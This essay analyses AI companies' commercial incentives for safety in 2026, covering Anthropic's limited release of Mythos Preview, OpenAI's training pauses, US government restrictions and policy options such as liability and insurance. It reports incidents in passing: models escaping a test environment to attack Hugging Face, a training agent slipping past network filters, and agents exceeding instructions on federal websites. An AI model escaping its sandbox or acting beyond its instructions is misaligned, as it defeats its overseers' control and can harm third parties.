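An unreliable AI agent could do an enterprise a lot of harm. If a bank's agent deletes records or leaks customers' data, the bank loses money and may face a fine. Large companies also have legal and security departments that can restrict or block new software. CNAS therefore hopes for a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete to show that their models are reliable.

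But the bank, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, is paying to protect itself. It even loses a little whenever a safeguard against attacks on strangers interrupts its programmers. Enterprise demand therefore helps most with dangers that also cause everyday trouble, such as agents that ignore their instructions.

Consumers put less pressure on companies to be cautious. CNAS thinks they worry about having their personal information stolen, but much less about whether the products they use make everyone's computers less secure. Few people study how an online service handles their data, so a company can't expect to win many customers by explaining its safeguards.

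A government has more reason than any other customer to care about harm to third parties, because it must deal with an epidemic or a power failure whoever the victims are. But its armed forces and police may want fewer limits on what a model will do. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon was about such limits. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that in March 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk" and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Several agencies then worked around the ban to test whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview could help with defense. In this case the government punished caution, since Anthropic risked losing its government sales by keeping its limits.

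### Do buyers choose the safer model?

A business that wants a safer model has trouble identifying one. AI companies publish a safety report, or model card, with each new model, but CNAS points out that these reports follow no common format and mainly address other developers. METR and Epoch AI write mostly for researchers. CNAS fears that businesses will either buy riskier AI than they realize or buy none at all. In the Census Bureau surveys it cites, only 18% of US businesses used AI for any purpose. Some of the others may be waiting for better assurance, though many may have no use for AI yet.

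In July 2026, OpenAI gave customers a reason to reconsider when it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face. Its enterprise revenue still grew 32% that month. Its total revenue rose 49%, from $6.7 billion in the second quarter (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*) to about $10 billion in the third.

The revenue growth doesn't prove that customers ignored the incident. Contracts can run for months, and revenue might have grown faster without it. Customers also had no obviously safer company to turn to, since every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Still, if many businesses chose their AI mainly on safety, we would expect to see some sign of it in these figures.

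Anthropic reported much higher revenue than OpenAI in the second quarter and has long been more outspoken about safety, but its success with programmers is a simpler explanation for the revenue gap than its stance on safety. Part of the gap also comes from accounting. Most customer complaints about safeguards have been that they block too much.

Employees may reward caution more than customers do. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its training in August. Its head of safety systems and its head of ethics had already left. Skilled researchers are scarce and can move to a rival, so a company has a commercial reason to keep them even if no customer asks about safety.

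### What did it cost Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview?

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations in April 2026 to give defenders time to repair their software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to have similar models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. OpenAI was already preparing one for a limited release, and GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within about a month, much sooner than Graham had expected. Just Security reports that at least one group also gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

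Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its share offering, when strong sales would have been especially welcome.

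Withholding the model probably cost Anthropic some revenue. The company took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. If releasing the model earlier would have raised revenue by 10% for those nine weeks, waiting cost about $800 million. The 10% is invented, but a loss of that size could easily have gone unnoticed because revenue more than doubled from the previous quarter.

Outside tests confirmed that the model was unusually good at hacking, so the danger was real, but Anthropic may also have benefited from the publicity of withholding it. Skeptics can argue that the announcement was excellent advertising, since few products get as much attention as one that its maker calls too dangerous to sell, and the first customers were some of the world's largest technology companies. Graham also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available,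 so it may not have given up a launch.

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. A company that has sold all its capacity can offer a new model only by selling less of an old one. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. If each token needed twice the computing, switching customers to the new model would have brought in no extra revenue. If it needed only 1.5 times as much, Anthropic would have earned a third more from the same computers. Anthropic doesn't publish how much computing each token needs. Rijo's report that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter suggests that capacity was tight by then, but this is weak evidence about April.

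Anthropic most likely took a real danger seriously at a time when doing so did fairly little harm to its business. It is much less clear what the company would do if caution meant losing its largest customers to a rival for a year. Anthropic also did not choose all of the later restraint, since the Trump administration reportedly opposed its plan to admit another 70 organizations.

### OpenAI's pauses

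On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, but smaller runs went ahead so that researchers could study the models' behavior, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

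A second pause followed in September. An agent in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but on September 20 it found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

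OpenAI described the "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures in August. Outsiders can see only a few of these costs:

- Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face attack probably took $4 million to $15 million of computing. OpenAI was earning about $74 million a day in the second quarter, so this was between one and five hours' revenue.
- Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use. This is a continuing expense and is likely to matter far more than the investigation.
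- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the August pause would delay later models but not the next ones, according to 刘. Any lost sales would therefore appear only months afterward.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because heavy use of Astra had strained its computing capacity. There was no sign that the safety measures had put buyers off.

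Some online commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that companies might use safety to explain away disappointing training runs, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do. OpenAI decided when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and nobody else could overrule it. But OpenAI was also under pressure to speed up. Its revenue had grown 18% between the first and second quarters, far less than Anthropic's, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed. A pause was awkward to explain to them, which makes it more believable that OpenAI was worried about safety.

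In August, Anthropic argued in a report that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. Freedman told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned.

In September, Altman acknowledged that the shift toward safety would have a cost but be worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). By November 30, OpenAI was proposing safety standards that competing labs would share, in *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, but if every lab follows the same rule, each knows what its rivals have to do. At each new level of capability, a company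 would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal doesn't specify where the first level is or what evidence would be good enough, the points most likely to cause disagreement.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. CNAS recommends that the US government say explicitly which kinds of cooperation on safety it allows. Such permission should be narrow, so that companies allowed to agree on how to monitor a model cannot also agree on prices.

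### What the US government did in 2026

The US government restricted several models in 2026, although it has no general licensing law for AI. When the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had to withdraw both for 19 days. If the company lost 10% of its revenue over that period, which is again an invented figure, the loss was about $240 million. Whatever the actual loss, the order showed every AI company that it could lose a product if its safeguards were weak.

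Two weeks after that order, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. A June executive order had also called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, though it disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by the legal affairs site Lawfare, argued that the result is a licensing system in practice. The request to OpenAI is hard to call voluntary, because the government had just forced a competitor's products off the market.

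These actions penalize companies for some risks they would otherwise ignore, but the penalty depends on what alarms officials. In June, officials acted over flaws that weaker models could also find. The rules are also hard to follow in advance because, according to Axios, the government had not published the details of its review process by August. When the standard is unknown, companies can't tell which safeguards are worth buying, and officials have more room to favor companies they like.

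The policy could also change quickly. In September, after OpenAI's second pause, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A company planning a many-month training run can't count on either strict or lenient rules.

### Which policies make a company pay for the harm it causes?

A useful test of any policy is whether it makes the company bear harm that it now ignores.

| Policy | Does the company bear more of the harm? | Main weakness |
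|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Yes, if victims can trace the harm and the company can pay | Fails for the largest disasters |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, in advance, through premiums | Insurers struggle to price the risk and limit what they cover |
| Government purchasing rules | Partly, through lost contracts | Only as strict as the agency that is buying |
| Disclosure | Only if customers, investors or officials react | Victims may have no way to react |
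| Testing before release | No, but it can prevent the harm | Misses dangers during training and internal use |

**Liability** meets the test best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Nobody knows how US courts would divide the blame between the company that trained a model, the company that built a product on it and the customer who used it. CNAS wants Congress to settle this in advance. It also warns against a broad exemption like Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from responsibility for what their users post. Legal scholars think Section 230 probably doesn't cover AI-generated content, because the model produces the content itself. Courts will also need a standard of reasonable care, which published best practices for testing and monitoring could supply.

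**Insurance** would matter most for small companies. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion sells a capability with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing an enormous disaster. Its owners can lose only the $1 billion, so their expected loss is $1 million a year. If the law required the start-up to carry $50 billion of cover, the premium would have to be at least $50 million a year, and the start-up would have a strong reason to buy safeguards that lowered the premium. The same requirement would hardly change the incentives of a company worth $1 trillion, which already has more than $50 billion to lose.

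This works only if insurers can tell good safeguards from bad ones. CNAS reports that some large insurers are excluding AI from their general policies because they can't estimate the risks. It suggests having independent bodies certify AI products, which would also help businesses that can't make sense of model cards.

**Purchasing rules** are quick to introduce because a government can write them into its own contracts. A company that meets a strict government standard can advertise that to cautious businesses, and other buyers can copy the standard. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a warning that an agency can also use its buying power to weaken safeguards.

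**Disclosure** is a small burden on companies and helps other policies work, since courts and insurers need to know what happened. CNAS proposes requiring companies to report confidentially to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, about serious misalignment, AI-enabled attacks on American targets, or a model crossing a weapons-related threshold. The requirement would also cover models used only internally. Securities law already requires a little disclosure of this kind, and Anthropic gave its clearest statement about automated research in its share prospectus. However, disclosing a danger doesn't make the company bear the harm unless someone acts on the information.

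**Testing before release** can prevent a disaster that no company could pay for. CAISI had agreements with several developers by spring 2026. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, however, and the September agent escaped its restrictions during training. A test just before launch would have come too late to prevent either incident. For the most capable models, outside testers would need access before the company uses them internally, and someone outside the company would need the power to stop the work.

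Choosing which models to cover is also difficult. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act, depends on legal thresholds for the amount of computing used in training, while the company's own Preparedness Framework does not. Computing is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it could miss a model that became dangerous with less. Capability is more closely related to danger, but it is harder to measure and easier to dispute.

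CNAS thinks detailed technical rules would soon be out of date and prefers flexible policies that change companies' incentives. That approach is reasonable for most harms, but inadequate for a catastrophe whose damage would exceed the company's worth, because no financial incentive can then be strong enough. For catastrophes of that size, a rule has to state who can stop a project and on what evidence.

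### Would strict rules help the largest companies or foreign rivals?

Rules often burden small companies more than large ones. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion at the end of July, so testing and paperwork that cost $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of it. The same work would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. If the rules drive small companies out, safety policy could also become harder to enforce. CNAS warns that a government might struggle to regulate a company with a monopoly on powerful AI, because society would depend too heavily on that company.

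A blanket exemption for small companies would be a mistake, because a start-up with a dangerous model can do as much damage as a large company and has less to lose. A better rule would exempt models without dangerous capabilities, whoever makes them, and have a public body do the testing free of charge. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models, so they would then face little extra cost.

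Customers who already pay far more for a better closed model are unlikely to switch to foreign open-weight models, many of them Chinese, over the cost of safeguards. CNAS cites estimates that open-weight models have about 30% of the market and cost around 90% less than comparable closed ones. It also cites reports that safeguards use 5% to 16% of the computing needed to run leading models. If a job costs $10 on a closed model and $1 on an open one, it would still cost $8.40 on the closed model even if removing the safeguards cut the price by 16%.

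Blocking legitimate work is a more serious problem. If a safeguard stops a biologist from using Fable 5 for a vaccine project, the biologist has a good reason to download another model, which the safeguard doesn't cover. Trusted access reduces this problem for users who qualify, but dangerous users will also switch to other models.

Just Security concludes that safeguards will work only if they cover every model with dangerous capabilities, including Chinese open-weight models, and that this will require negotiation as well as regulation. According to Condon, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, which falls well short of agreeing on limits. CNAS would also support American open-weight models with better safety standards. That could win customers from Chinese companies, but users can remove safeguards from American open-weight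 models as well as Chinese ones.

### Which safety work needs outside money?

AI companies will do some safety work whether or not anyone donates money for it. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on a better monitor for coding agents. AI companies need such monitors to satisfy banks and to avoid another incident like the one at Hugging Face, so they might have spent $8 million on the same work themselves. In that case, the donation would add only $2 million of monitoring and free the companies to spend their $8 million on something else. Spending the $10 million on ways to verify an international AI treaty would displace almost no company spending, because no customer buys them.

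This is a good reason for donors to look first at work that no customer pays for, such as policy advocacy, repairs to free software, and alignment research too speculative to improve a product soon. But commercially useful work can still deserve support. A company may keep its monitor secret, while a foundation can publish one that every developer can use. A company may also be satisfied with a method that only makes its model look safe if customers can't tell whether it is.

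A more radical version of the argument is that preventing small, visible accidents may do harm. Such accidents persuade companies and governments to take the risks seriously, as the Hugging Face attack did, so fewer accidents could mean weaker precautions when the models become more dangerous. Relying on accidents for this would be reckless, because nobody can ensure that they stay small, and the political response may be disappointing anyway, as Trump's was in September.
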